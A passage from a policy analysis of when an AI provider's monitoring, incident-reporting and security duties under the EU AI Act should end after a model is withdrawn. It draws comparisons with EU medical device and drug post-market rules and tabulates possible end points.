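Regulators can also act on products built on the model, which are AI systems and so fall directly under the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall. A regulator could publish hashes of the affected files to help companies find copies in their own systems, although these would not match modified copies. It could also ask large cloud companies to stop offering the model.

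Testing remains useful even if nobody can remove every copy. If a re-evaluation shows that modified copies can exploit a common type of software flaw, defenders can fix flaws of that type first. If it shows that the copies can help design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order can screen for the relevant sequences. Someone other than the provider may need to pay for these tests, because the provider may have stopped monitoring by then and use outside its own systems is hard to see.

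The Code leaves it unclear whether the provider's own monitoring duty has ended at that point. It ends the duty with "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market" but does not specify who has to stop supplying the model. A provider could argue that it retired the model when it closed the download page. A regulator could argue that the model has not been retired if cloud companies still offer it commercially. The provider's reading is more practical for a small company with no control over those hosts, but it also lets a large company end its monitoring by closing its download page.

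### How device and drug regulators handle the same problem

EU guidance on medical devices gives a clearer end date. MDCG advises that manufacturers must keep updating a safety report until the last device they sold reaches the end of its intended lifetime. If an implant has a shelf life of three years and an intended lifetime of ten, the manufacturer can stop 13 years after selling the last one. The guidance caps the period at 10 years for devices outside the body and 15 years for implants.

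The report can become simpler after sales stop, but it should still cover at least complaints, serious incidents, corrective actions, trends, and relevant research and databases. Regulators can ask to see it. An AI provider could have a similarly reduced duty after withdrawing a model. It would keep a channel open for complaints, report incidents and follow published research, but would not have to run new evaluations on fixed dates.

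The comparison is weaker for deciding how long the reduced duty should last, because a patient keeps an implant for years, but customers can't use a hosted model once the provider switches it off. The period for a hosted model should depend mainly on how long its effects take to appear. One year would comfortably cover a delay like OpenAI's in the Medicare case, but flaws in software written by a model might take much longer to be discovered.

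Under MDCG guidance, a manufacturer may also have to tell regulators about a lasting, voluntary halt to sales, unless the decision was commercial. An AI regulator has even more need to know when a provider withdraws a model for safety reasons, because the provider may still sell others with the same base model or training.

The device rules also cover groups of products that share a report. If the device that sets the group's schedule leaves the market, the manufacturer must continue the group's existing updates. A withdrawn AI model can raise a similar problem if the provider used it as the reference model for a "similarly safe or safer" model that is still on sale. Once the provider stops monitoring the reference model, it may miss evidence that the comparison was wrong. A rule could require the provider to keep reviewing the old model as long as the comparison depends on it.

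Drug regulators can ask the makers of generics for safety reports after a drug's original manufacturer has left the market. If the original provider of an open-weight model closed down, an AI regulator could similarly ask the largest company still hosting the model to report incidents.

### Ways to end the duty

A drafter has several ways to set an end point.

| The duty ends | Main advantage | Main weakness |
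|---|---|---|
| On the last day of supply | Easy to check | Misses late harms, internal use and stored copies |
| A fixed time after the last day of supply | Easy to check and covers some late harms | The length is partly arbitrary |
| When the provider deletes every copy it holds | Removes the risk of later theft | Hard to verify, and prevents further tests |
| When a freely available model is at least as capable | Saves money on models that add little risk | Requires a separate comparison for each risk |
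| When the regulator agrees | Can account for unusual cases | Takes the regulator's time |

The duties should end at different times. Scheduled evaluations can end once the provider stops both supplying the model to others and using it internally. Incident reporting should continue for a fixed period after that, and the provider should keep records beyond the end of the reporting duty so that investigators can use them. Security duties should last until the provider deletes the model or an equally capable one is freely available. If the provider brings the model back, the full duties should resume before anyone regains access.

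For open-weight models, the regulator probably needs to decide when the provider's duties end, since people may never stop using the model. There is a precedent in the Commission's guidelines. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new reasons why the model no longer presents such a risk. A provider could similarly apply to end its duties for an old open-weight model by showing that newer free models are better at every dangerous task.

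The rule would also have to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. If the duty ended by default, a busy regulator could accidentally release a dangerous model from oversight, but if it continued, a small developer could spend years monitoring a model that nobody wanted to misuse. A 60-day deadline, with one extension if the regulator gives reasons, would limit the delay, and the regulator could reopen the case if someone found a new danger in the model.
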